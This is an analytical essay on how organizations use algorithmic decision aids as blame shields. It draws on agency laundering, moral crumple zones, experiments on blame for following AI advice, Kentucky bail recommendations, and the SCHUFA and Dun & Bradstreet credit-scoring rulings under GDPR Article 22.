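# Designing AI decision aids that cannot easily serve as blame shields

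## What a blame shield is and how an organization makes one

A blame shield is a recommendation or procedure that lets the people responsible for a decision avoid answering for it. A decision aid, which is software that gives a person a score, flag, match or recommendation and leaves them to decide, can serve as one. Banks use decision aids to assess loan applicants, welfare agencies to choose claims to investigate, police forces to suggest who appears in a photograph, and armed forces to propose targets. In each case a person keeps formal authority over the outcome but can point to the software's advice when asked to explain it. People could use committees and rulebooks in the same way long before software existed.

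In an invented case, a woman with a back injury applies for a disability benefit. The ministry's software compares her form with past claims and flags hers as probably unfounded, and a caseworker refuses the claim. When she asks why, the caseworker answers that the system flagged it. The manager says that staff are free to override the software by departing from its recommendation, so the refusal was the caseworker's own decision. The vendor that supplied the software replies that its product only makes recommendations and that the ministry chose the score at which a flag appears. The minister tells parliament that the ministry bought a tested product and that trained staff take every decision. All four statements could be true, but the woman still does not know why she was refused, and nobody she has spoken to accepts that it is their job to tell her.

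The ministry here is the deployer, the organization that uses a decision aid. It has failed to arrange answerability, the duty to explain and justify a decision to those entitled to ask, whether or not punishment follows. This is close to the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies to machine learning. For Bovens, an actor is accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to explain itself to a forum, such as an oversight committee, a journalist or the people harmed, and to face the forum's questions, judgment and possible sanctions. Cooper and colleagues take this to mean that any accountability scheme must specify who answers, for what, to whom and under which circumstances, and the ministry has specified none of these.

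Having to answer for a harm is also different from having caused it. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, uses "responsibility" for contributing to an outcome and "accountability" for having to answer for it or suffer sanctions, and argues that the two need to correspond. They can still differ for good reason. A minister, for example, can owe an explanation for code she has never seen. Cooper and colleagues note that an accountability scheme may pick out someone because of their rank or ability to explain, even if they did not directly cause the harm.

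### Agency laundering and the two chairs

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, give an exact account of how a shield comes into being. Their term, agency laundering, means obscuring one's own responsibility by giving a process part of the work and presenting it as neutral or reliable. The comparison is with a criminal who mixes illicit cash into the takings of an honest business. An agent launders its agency when five conditions hold together:

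1. The agent is morally responsible for some domain.
2. The agent ensures that something else (a process, a person or an entity) has some causal responsibility in that domain.
3. The agent credits that other thing's actions, openly or by implication, with morally relevant qualities such as relevance, neutrality or reliability.
4. By doing 2 and 3, the agent obscures how far its own actions caused what happened.
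5. Because of 4, the agent fails to account adequately for events for which it is morally responsible.

Causal responsibility means being a key part of the explanation of an event. Moral responsibility requires a role or general duty, a causal part in the outcome, and the capacity to deliberate and get at the relevant facts. Following the philosophers Angela Smith and Marina Oshana, Rubel and colleagues also hold that being responsible for something means being open to demands for justification. They therefore treat laundering as a separate wrong, because it keeps those demands from reaching the person who ought to meet them.

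Their test case is a department chair at an imaginary university who wants to get rid of phlogiston studies. She has the authority to cut the courses herself but wants to avoid angering the phlogiston scholars, so she hands the decision to a committee of people she knows want the field gone. When people complain, she says it was the committee's decision. All five conditions hold. The curriculum is her responsibility, she gave the committee a causal role in changing it, she let everyone assume the committee would weigh the evidence fairly, and this hid her own role. Describing how she delegated the decision therefore doesn't explain her reasons, since she delegated it to get this result.

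In a second version, the chair again thinks the field should be cut, and she knows it has so little support that any full committee will vote against it. She still delegates the decision, because she believes departments should be governed democratically. Conditions 1 to 3 hold as before, and condition 4 plausibly does too, because the committee may still obscure her part in putting the field up for review. Condition 5 fails because her colleagues will ask her to account for forming the committee, and that is all she has to account for.

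Both chairs want the verdict, know it in advance, and act through other people. They differ in whether the explanation they give is the real one. Relying on advice, even predictable advice, is therefore not wrong in itself. Because the two chairs could leave identical minutes, an auditor can tell them apart only if someone has kept evidence of who picked the members and why.

Suppose the ministry's officials set the cut-off score so that one claim in ten would fail, because the budget required it, and then told claimants that the system had rated their claims weak. They would be doing what the first chair did, with the flag in place of the committee. If the ministry had published the cut-off and the budgetary reason, it could have refused the same people with the same software without disguising its own decision as the system's. The refusals might still be unjust, but the claimants would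 know whom to argue with and about what.

Laundering can occur even when the decision is sound. Rubel and colleagues imagine a trial court that deliberates properly over a sentence but writes only that it agrees with a risk-assessment report. Even if the sentence is right, the court has withheld its reasons.

### Neighbouring ideas

Perhaps nobody in the ministry planned this. Thompson describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organization's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the results. Machine learning involves still more people, since some frame the problem, others choose the data, train the model or monitor it, and they often build on components from other companies. Laundering requires an agent who obscures its own part, but the problem of many hands can arise even when everyone is candid. Being one of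 many contributors is still a poor excuse. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, observes that "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" would excuse everyone involved, so it cannot be valid for any of them. Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where no individual is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. The refused claim seems to be a case of fragmented responsibility, with the caseworker responsible for ignoring the medical evidence, the officials for the cut-off, and the vendor for what it told the ministry about errors. Thompson's remedy is to create more hands, with more precisely defined duties.

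The idea of the computer as scapegoat is older. Helen Nissenbaum described it in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in a computerized society, because people who have found one explanation for an error tend to underestimate the part that humans played. Cooper and colleagues (Nissenbaum among them) repeat a comparison between blaming a computer and blaming the bullet in a shooting, which is a cause of the death but intended nothing. When Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science undergraduates, 21%, or about six students, consistently held computers morally responsible for error. A sample this small shows little more than that the tendency exists. Scapegoating a machine means finding fault with it, whereas a launderer vouches for it, as condition 3 requires, so the minister who praises a tested product has no need to blame the software.

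Blame can also fall on the person nearest a failed system, even if that person had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technological system. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where headlines blamed human error although the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in the steam generator tank. Elish stresses that the structure of a system and the press coverage of an accident can create a moral crumple zone inadvertently.

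The term "accountability sink" comes from Dan Davies, a former banking regulator who wrote *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). In an interview, Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), Davies defines it as a mechanism that produces decisions with no identifiable human owner. A reading note on the book, Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, quotes a further requirement that the sink must prevent feedback from the person affected from changing how the system operates. The note's example is a hotel clerk who can offer a voucher when a room is not ready but cannot reach the executive who cut the cleaning staff. Davies set out to attack such arrangements, but after about a year he concluded that no modern economy could run on individual decisions alone and that some sinks are desirable. For example, people want a judge to follow written law rather than personal whim.

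Davies also proposes a "fundamental law" that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This seems right as a limit on punishment, and it would protect a caseworker whom the ministry forbids to override the system. But it is too strict as a limit on who can be asked for an explanation, because the vendor's engineer may be unable to reverse the refusal and still be the only person who can explain the score.

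The last of these ideas, the responsibility gap, would be the most useful to a ministry looking for an excuse. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that responsibility requires control, and that no one has control over a learning machine. Because the machine can change its own rules while in use, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do, so neither can justly be blamed. Matthias had in mind machines that act without human intervention, such as a program that diagnoses lung cancer. In a footnote, Matthias considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but calls this the trivial solution and rules it out only because the program is meant for places that have no expert. A decision aid is used by a human decision-maker, so on Matthias's own terms it creates no responsibility gap, at least while that person is in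 a position to check its output.

Several philosophers reject the responsibility gap more broadly. Tigard (2020) does so in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Kiener (2025) argues that responsibility is instead abundant, with many agents responsible for the harm that AI causes. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that gaps occur and welcomes some of them. Lisa Wiese and Charlotte Langer, writing on military targeting in Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024), hold that officials cannot plead lack of control when they simply did not exercise the control they had. For decision aids, those who deny the gap have the better case. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether true gaps exist, but they warn about how people use the claim that one does. Suppose a company sells a learning toy without fully testing whether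 it can knock over a toddler. If the company says after an injury that machine learning is too opaque for anyone to have foreseen it, it is claiming a gap to launder its agency.

### The two directions of the shield

The people in the benefit case rely on two statements to avoid blame. "The algorithm said so" protects the caseworker who made the decision. "A human made the final decision" protects those who chose and configured the tool, namely the vendor, the minister and the officials who set the cut-off. Experiments can test how readily listeners accept either statement.

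The five conditions fit the second sentence as well as the first, because the "something else" in condition 2 can be a person. The ministry gives the caseworker a causal part in each refusal and credits her with independent judgment. As with the two chairs, whether this is laundering depends on whether the account is true. A caseworker with the whole file, enough time and real freedom to override has made the decision. If she has three minutes, a score and a manager who queries every override, she is in Elish's crumple zone, because she has little control over the decision and the people who set those terms had plenty.

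An organization can use both sentences at once. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that calling an AI agent, a system that carries out a task without a prompt at each step, "autonomous" appears to explain a failure without identifying anyone responsible for it. The workers whose unseen corrections keep the system reliable remain exposed to liability. Preventing people from shifting blame in one direction can also make it easier to shift it in the other. If the ministry makes the caseworker sign each refusal, she can no longer say that the algorithm decided, but the vendor can use her signature to blame her.

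### Deliberate cover and automation bias

Some people rely on a recommendation without trying to hide anything. A caseworker with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, sincerely believes that the flag settles the matter. An official who buys the software to make unpopular refusals look technical doesn't believe this. Rubel and colleagues leave open how far laundering must be intentional, but they think their definition allows for inadvertent laundering. That makes sense from the claimant's point of view, because the claimant gets no explanation in either case.

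The two problems need different remedies. A biased caseworker needs time, the underlying evidence, an accurate indication of how often flags are wrong, and practice at catching bad ones. These measures won't deter the official, who may already see the errors. Only a record of what he chose and someone with the power to question him about it can do that. Threatening the caseworker with sanctions could backfire, because she may think following the flag is safest.

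Automation bias and using a tool for cover can produce the same long run of accepted recommendations. Overrides may help tell them apart, though this is an inference and not a tested method. A person with automation bias should accept convenient and inconvenient recommendations at similar rates, while someone using the tool for cover has a reason to follow only those that support the result he wants and override the rest.

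The two also combine when staff have the bias and their manager has the shield. For example, a manager might know that staff stop reading files at forty claims a day, but still set the quota at forty and tell complainants that staff weigh every claim with care. Under the standard in Thompson's *Designing Responsibility*, he cannot plead ignorance of a particular mistake if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. More training for the caseworkers would not change the quota that leads them to stop reading.

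## Whether following an algorithm's advice protects people from blame

A caseworker who suspects that a flag is wrong still has to decide whether to override it. Suppose that she cares only about protecting herself. Let q be the chance, in her view, that the recommendation is wrong. F is the blame she would face for following a wrong recommendation, O is the blame for overriding a right one, and c is the effort of overriding, such as writing a memo or persuading her manager. Following the flag costs her qF on average. Overriding it costs her (1 − q)O on average, plus c whatever happens. She overrides only if

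qF > (1 − q)O + c, which is the same as q > (O + c)/(F + O).

With F = 40, O = 100 and c = 5, the threshold is 105/140, or 0.75. If she thinks a flag is 60% likely to be wrong, her expected loss is 24 units if she follows it and 45 if she overrides it, so she refuses a claim she thinks is probably sound. With F = O = 100 and c = 0, the threshold drops to 0.5, and she protects herself by doing whatever she thinks is more likely to be right. The shield therefore harms claimants whose flags she thinks are between 50% and 75% likely to be wrong.

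In this example, effort matters much less than the imbalance in blame. Setting c alone to zero lowers the threshold only to 0.71, while raising F to 100 lowers it to about 0.53. But effort becomes decisive when F is smaller than c, because the threshold is then above 1 and she won't override even a flag she knows to be wrong.

The formula is oversimplified, since most caseworkers also care about the claimant. It also assumes that correct decisions bring no blame and that both kinds of error are equally likely to be discovered. But it shows that researchers would need to measure whether F is lower than O. Most experiments instead measure whether F is lower than the blame for making the same mistake without advice.

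### How observers assign blame

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found some evidence that delegating to an algorithm protects people from blame, in a laboratory experiment with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would decide another person's bonus. In one treatment the delegate was another participant, and in the other it was an algorithm that made errors at the same rate as the people in the room. The recipient of the bonus decision could then raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. After a failure, recipients gave an average of 8.53 units to people who had relied on their own answers and 12.96 to people who had delegated to the algorithm (p = 0.041). In the treatment with a human delegate, the averages were 7.29 and 8.26, a difference that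 could easily be due to chance.

Those averages are rewards, so the machine's user received a slightly larger reward (about 44 cents), not a smaller fine. Feier and colleagues tested the two treatments separately, but a significant result in one and an insignificant result in the other don't establish that machines and humans differ as delegates. Their participants also handed over the whole task, which users of a decision aid don't do.

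In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had decision-makers choose between keeping 100 points for themselves and taking 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice urging one of the options, written by another person or by the language model GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans could then spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, with each point removing three from the decision-maker. On average, they spent 5.41 points punishing people who had been selfish without advice, 4.34 on those who had followed selfish advice and 6.12 on those who had been selfish despite advice to be generous. Following selfish advice reduced the punishment by a fifth, and advice from GPT-4 gave about as much protection as advice from a person.

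This is one of the few experiments that provide both F and O. For AI advice alone, evaluators spent an average of 4.33 punishing people who followed selfish advice and 6.03 punishing people who defied generous advice, which gives a threshold of 0.58 if overriding takes no effort. They also spent a little punishing people who had behaved well, and spent more if those people had defied the AI (2.21) than if they had followed it (1.74). Counting those amounts raises the threshold to about 0.67. Everyone in the experiment knew which option was selfish, so these thresholds only translate its results into the terms of the caseworker's problem. Still, the distortion is fairly large for such small sums of money.

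Public officials may get less protection from following an algorithm's advice. In a set of American survey experiments, respondents read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation, after which the driver killed a pedestrian. Some read that the judge had decided alone, others that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had given advice. Across two samples totalling 2,765 people, respondents blamed the judge about 9% more when the judge had followed an algorithm's recommendation of probation than when the judge had decided alone, and about 6% more when the judge had overruled its recommendation of jail. Advice from a probation officer had a similar effect. In a third sample of 1,423 people, the differences were in the same direction but too small to distinguish from zero.

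In these results, respondents blamed a judge who followed the algorithm at least as much as one who overruled it, so following it gave the judge no shield. Respondents did blame the algorithm, but they didn't blame the judge any less for it. Many seem to have felt that a judge who agreed with the software had given up a duty to use independent judgment, although the statistical method behind that explanation is vulnerable to confounding. Respondents with the most trust in experts put about 33% more blame on a judge who overruled the algorithm than those with the least trust did. The blame for overruling may therefore depend a good deal on who is assigning it.

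Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, studied the organization's responsibility rather than the individual's. In their preregistered survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, respondents held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by staff. But they held a public body more responsible when it had developed the algorithm in-house than when the algorithm came from outside. So the ministry in the benefit case would gain little by blaming the algorithm, but might gain something by adding that a vendor built it.

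Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, report what looks like the opposite of protection from blame. In four studies (302, 602, 296 and 601 participants), people read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake with loan applications. They then divided responsibility between a human employee and the other team member on a scale from 0 to 100. The employee was assigned between 7 and 14 points more when the other member was an AI than when it was a human colleague. This held even when participants imagined themselves as the employee, and for both minor filing errors and falsified finances. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect partly to a belief that an AI has less autonomy than a person.

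This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the human absorbs blame that belongs to the system. But the studies have no condition in which the employee works alone. In the second study, participants assigned about 65 of 100 blame points to the human with an AI partner, leaving about 35 for the AI. An employee might well prefer that to receiving all 100. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the four studies, which all use the same kind of story about bank loans.

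### What decision-makers do to avoid blame

A blame shield changes people's behaviour only if they expect it to work, and participants in the logic-puzzle experiment apparently did not expect delegating to a machine to protect them from blame. Of the 73 who could delegate to a machine, 41 did, compared with 35 of the 76 who could delegate to a person. Feier and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two rates. The number of puzzles participants thought they had got wrong did predict whether they delegated.

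Managers in another experiment were more calculating. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch asked 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland to set next year's production of walking aids. They gave the managers a deliberately poor sales forecast, described as coming from either a marketing expert or an AI. Managers whose own forecast missed by more than 10% had to write a justification of at least 200 characters. In some groups, however, managers who left the advice unchanged did not have to justify themselves, no matter how wrong it was.

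That exemption sets F at zero by rule, at least as far as paperwork goes. When the adviser was a human expert, the exemption cut the managers' average correction from 5.05% to 2.76%, so they left more of a bad forecast in place. With an AI adviser, the average correction did not fall (5.18% without the exemption and 5.99% with it), even though the rule protected both groups equally. Aschauer and colleagues argue that managers doubt whether a superior would accept blaming a machine. Managers who felt more at ease interacting with the AI did correct it less. The researchers treat this ease as a measure of the AI's perceived social competence. The two groups with the exemption had only 23 and 33 managers, and the difference between human and AI advisers falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.059).

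Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found the opposite preference in two experiments with 5,639 participants, who delegated more often to an AI than to another participant. They could either choose between a $5 donation for one child's mosquito net and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children, or delegate the choice. The experimenters paid out one in ten of the real donations. In the first experiment, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was another participant. In the second, which used representative samples from Germany and the United States, the shares were 27.8% and 18.3%.

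To test whether people were trying to avoid responsibility, Hüholt and Szech made the second experiment's donation hypothetical for some participants. Making the donation real raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7% and lowered delegation to a person from 20.7% to 15.9%. Those who delegated reported feeling less responsible, and the drop was larger with an AI. Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated its moral abilities more highly when the decision was real (2.81 on a five-point scale, against 2.63), while those who could delegate to a person rated the AI the same in both cases. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people exaggerate the AI's competence to justify handing it the decision.

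The participants' explanations only partly fit this. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI wrote that it would decide better, and only 19% mentioned passing on responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 44% mentioned responsibility and 4% a better decision. The first group may have sincerely trusted the AI, or they may have cited trust because it seemed a more respectable reason. Crediting a process with reliability is the third condition of agency laundering, and these people may have been doing this for their own benefit, since no observer was going to punish them.

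That may also explain why the donors preferred a machine and the managers didn't. Donors facing a difficult choice only have to satisfy their own consciences, while managers need an excuse their boss will accept.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compares. Nyilasy and colleagues compare an AI partner with a human partner, while the drunk-driving surveys compare an advised judge with an unadvised one. Someone could carry more blame with an AI partner than with a human partner and still carry less than if she had acted alone. Leib and colleagues asked about both responsibility and punishment. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, evaluators shifted slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one (35.7 points out of 100, against 37.8), but the punishment didn't differ.

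The way researchers ask about blame can affect the answers. A slider between two parties forces respondents to take blame from one in order to give it to the other. The drunk-driving surveys let people rate each actor separately, so respondents could blame the algorithm without blaming the judge any less. Separate ratings seem the better guide for an organization deciding whom to discipline, or a court deciding who pays, because the total amount of blame doesn't have to stay fixed.

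The decision-makers' roles also differ. A judge's job is to exercise judgment, so relying on software can look like a failure to do it. In the points game the wrong was selfishness, and advice to be selfish makes the act look less like the decision-maker's own idea. Someone who makes an honest mistake has no bad motive for the advice to excuse. The evaluators were sometimes people who had lost money, as in the logic-puzzle experiment, and sometimes bystanders reading about a death. Punishing cost them real money in one case and was free in the others. Because the experiments vary all of these things at once, we can't tell from them which one affects blame most.

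I think following an algorithm's bad advice gives private individuals modest protection from blame, and gives officials little or none when the general public is judging them.

### Kentucky's bail judges

The best evidence from real decisions comes from Kentucky's bail courts. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions that judges made there between March 2011 and June 2013. Throughout that period, court staff scored defendants with the same checklist, which added points for factors such as a pending case or a missed court date and sorted people into low, moderate and high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the court officer a reason over the phone, which could be as short as "flight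 risk".

Because the scoring stayed the same, Albright could separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. After the law, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. Just below the cut-off between moderate and high risk, the rise was 6.2 points from a base of 16%. Judges could already hear the risk level before the law, which suggests that the recommendation mattered for more than the information it carried.

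The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring, and this could also explain some of the change. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other cases, Albright attributes a 30–40% rise in lenient decisions near the cut-off to the recommendation itself. As a further check, Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, whose low-risk label could hardly have surprised a judge. Their rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points.

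Albright's explanation is that the legislature's recommendation gave judges "reputational cover". If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, her mistake is visible, and the recommendation lets her share the blame. The mistake of jailing someone unnecessarily stays hidden because, as McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*, nobody can observe whether they would have turned up for trial.

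In the formula, O is close to zero for a Kentucky judge who wrongly overrides the recommendation, because the recommendation is to release. If O = 0, c = 5 and the cover lowers F from 100 to 40, the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.125. A judge who used to require money bail whenever the risk of trouble exceeded one in twenty would now do so only when it exceeded one in eight. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with judges continuing to override the recommendation in roughly half of the cases it covered.

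Albright observed the judges' decisions but not the blame they expected. The judges may have deferred to the legislature out of respect, or found it easier to go along than to give a reason. In the April 2025 version of the paper, Albright writes of reduced liability for mistakes, but an undated abstract on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis refers more loosely to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which could include effort as well as blame. More lenient bail also did not necessarily reduce the number of people in jail. The American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms of this type in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. Some of the defendants who benefited from the recommendation would presumably have paid their bail and been released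 anyway.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, they became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards their decisions returned to normal. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detentions seem to have benefited the judges more than public safety. The drunk-driving surveys suggest that following the algorithm would not have protected these judges much from public blame. But a judge acts on the blame she expects, and she may be thinking of an opponent's campaign rather than the average survey respondent.

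### Cover for an unpopular decision

Kentucky is also the best argument against trying to remove every shield. The legislature wanted fewer people to wait for trial in jail because they could not pay, and judges had good reason to fear a single release going wrong. Before the law, judges released 32% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The new recommendation to do so covered about 90% of all cases. According to Albright, a cut-off based on existing practice would have recommended release only for scores below 4, but the state chose scores below 14. The state was using the tool to change policy, and protection from blame helped judges go along with a policy that could have lost them their seats.

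Anyone who thinks too many people were in jail before trial has reason to welcome that cover. McKay notes that even a few days in jail can lead to a defendant losing a job and make a conviction more likely, since people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. Removing the cover would raise F again and leave O near zero, and a self-protective judge would go back to requiring money bail at the slightest risk. In the benefit case, a low F is harmful because it makes the caseworker too slow to override. In Kentucky, the judges were too quick to be harsh, and lowering F made them more lenient. Whether a shield does good therefore depends on which errors people can see and on the quality of the recommendation. Albright's results show that judges became more lenient, but not that the additional releases were right.

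The Kentucky arrangement also differs from the ministry's because legislators wrote the recommendation into a public statute, so a voter who objects to the policy knows whom to blame. A judge who says that the legislature recommended release is telling the truth, much like the department chair who sincerely wanted a democratic vote. The judge still owes an explanation for the individual case, because she could have decided otherwise by saying two words on the phone. If she claimed that the law required release, she would be hiding her own part in the decision.

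This protection from blame lasts only while the tool keeps making the recommendation. Albright cites Hausman's research on US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where the release rate fell by half after the agency's tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the fall can't be attributed to the missing recommendation alone.

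## Credit: when the lender and the scoring company point at each other

A Kentucky voter who disliked the bail recommendations could find out who had written them, but a person denied a loan may struggle to find out who is responsible, because several companies contribute to the decision. Banks and phone companies report how their customers pay. A scoring company uses those reports to calculate a score estimating how likely an applicant is to pay. The lender compares the score with a cut-off, often considering income and existing debts as well, and the applicant learns the result from a clerk or a web page.

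The applicant's question can go unanswered at every handover. The clerk sees the result but may not know the rule behind it. The lender knows its own cut-off but not how the scoring company calculated the score. The scoring company knows its formula but not what the lender did with the score, and it depends on its suppliers for the facts. Each can truthfully send the applicant to the next. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes decades of this in Germany as a game of ping-pong and calls it organised irresponsibility.

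### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, holds records on 67.9 million people and handles about 320,000 inquiries a day, according to PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. In July 2018 a woman known in the court papers as OQ applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, calculated with a scorecard made specially for that bank's loans. TeamBank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no missed payments on file for her.

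When OQ asked for an explanation, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that it only supplied information to its partners, who made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, for guidance, which it gave in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

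The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company that makes such a decision must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, and the dispute was over whether producing it counted as a decision.

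The European Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to offer a contract. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ information about its scoring logic. The bank might have to, but couldn't, because a lender generally doesn't have that information. The court called this a gap in legal protection and read "decision" broadly to close it. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

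Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

The ruling weakens the defence that a human made the final decision. If bank staff nearly always follow the score, their formal authority to decide doesn't make it mere advice. The same reasoning could apply well beyond credit, for example to a benefits ministry whose caseworkers refuse nearly every flagged claim. *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), published by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information on the day of the judgment, called the ruling groundbreaking for AI-based decisions in general.

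### Proving that the score mattered

The weak point is "draws strongly", which describes the lender's behaviour, so the scoring company can dispute whether it applies. SCHUFA welcomed the ruling. Aussiedlerbote's *Schufa score must not be the sole determinant of creditworthiness* quotes SCHUFA as saying that customers found the scores important but "generally not the only decisive factor". An applicant could hardly show otherwise without seeing the bank's files.

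PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes how German courts then disagreed about how much an applicant had to prove. In April 2025 the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that SCHUFA's score determines companies' decisions, because they pay for it and SCHUFA is so central to the market. SCHUFA failed to rebut the presumption, and the court awarded the claimant €3,000. Higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg required specific proof that the score had determined the individual decision. They had a reasonable argument, since German law requires lenders to consider income and other factors as well.

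Germany's Federal Court of Justice settled much of this on 21 October 2026. It held that if the scoring company SCHUFA sends a lender a score and a refusal promptly follows, courts presume that the score caused the refusal. SCHUFA must then show that it didn't, which gives the company a reason to find out what lenders do with its scores. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case. A man had received a table of every score SCHUFA had sent out about him over the previous twelve months. For inquiries from the same bank, his estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA gave no reason for the difference.

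The same judgment narrowed what people can ask for. A court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose how it weighted its criteria. The Federal Court overturned that order and sent four cases back to Dresden, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported. A person now gets the more detailed explanation only after a concrete disadvantage, such as a failed loan application. Hubrig objects that this reduces a right to information to a way to limit damage afterwards. The objection seems right for anyone planning a large purchase. They can still ask at any time which data SCHUFA holds and have errors corrected, but they won't learn which entries lower their score most until a lender has turned them down.

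A new section of Germany's data protection act, in force since 20 November 2026, covers both producing and using scores, and creates an exception to Article 22 for scoring. The old section regulated only their use, and the Wiesbaden court doubted that it could authorise producing them. SCHUFA can now accept that its score is a decision and still have a legal basis for making it, which leaves the quality of the explanation as the main point of dispute. In *§ 37a Bundesdatenschutzgesetz*, a document of the Bavarian parliament (Bayerischer Landtag), the Free Voters group has already proposed a review of whether the new information duties are sufficient and whether companies should have to inform people without being asked.

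Before the Federal Court ruled, PayTechLaw advised lenders that want to avoid giving the score a "determining role" to show that they assessed the application holistically, possibly by documenting human involvement. As with the benefit caseworker, a note that a human was involved is misleading unless the employee really weighed the whole application, and a lender that complies with a misleading note has created a new blame shield.

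### What explanation the scoring company owes

The leading case on what an explanation must contain began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her suggested very good credit standing, but the operator had apparently acted on the opposite result.

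An Austrian court found in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The agency added nothing to it, but the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the judgment, said it was satisfied. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna administrative court thought she should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

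In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the European Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty, and complexity was no excuse for not explaining. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency had produced two conflicting assessments, it had to explain the difference.

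The European Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. It rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. This seems a sensible compromise, because someone outside the company can compare the explanation with the real calculation, but it depends on the regulator being willing to look. In CK's case, the enforcing authority had accepted an answer that contradicted the refusal.

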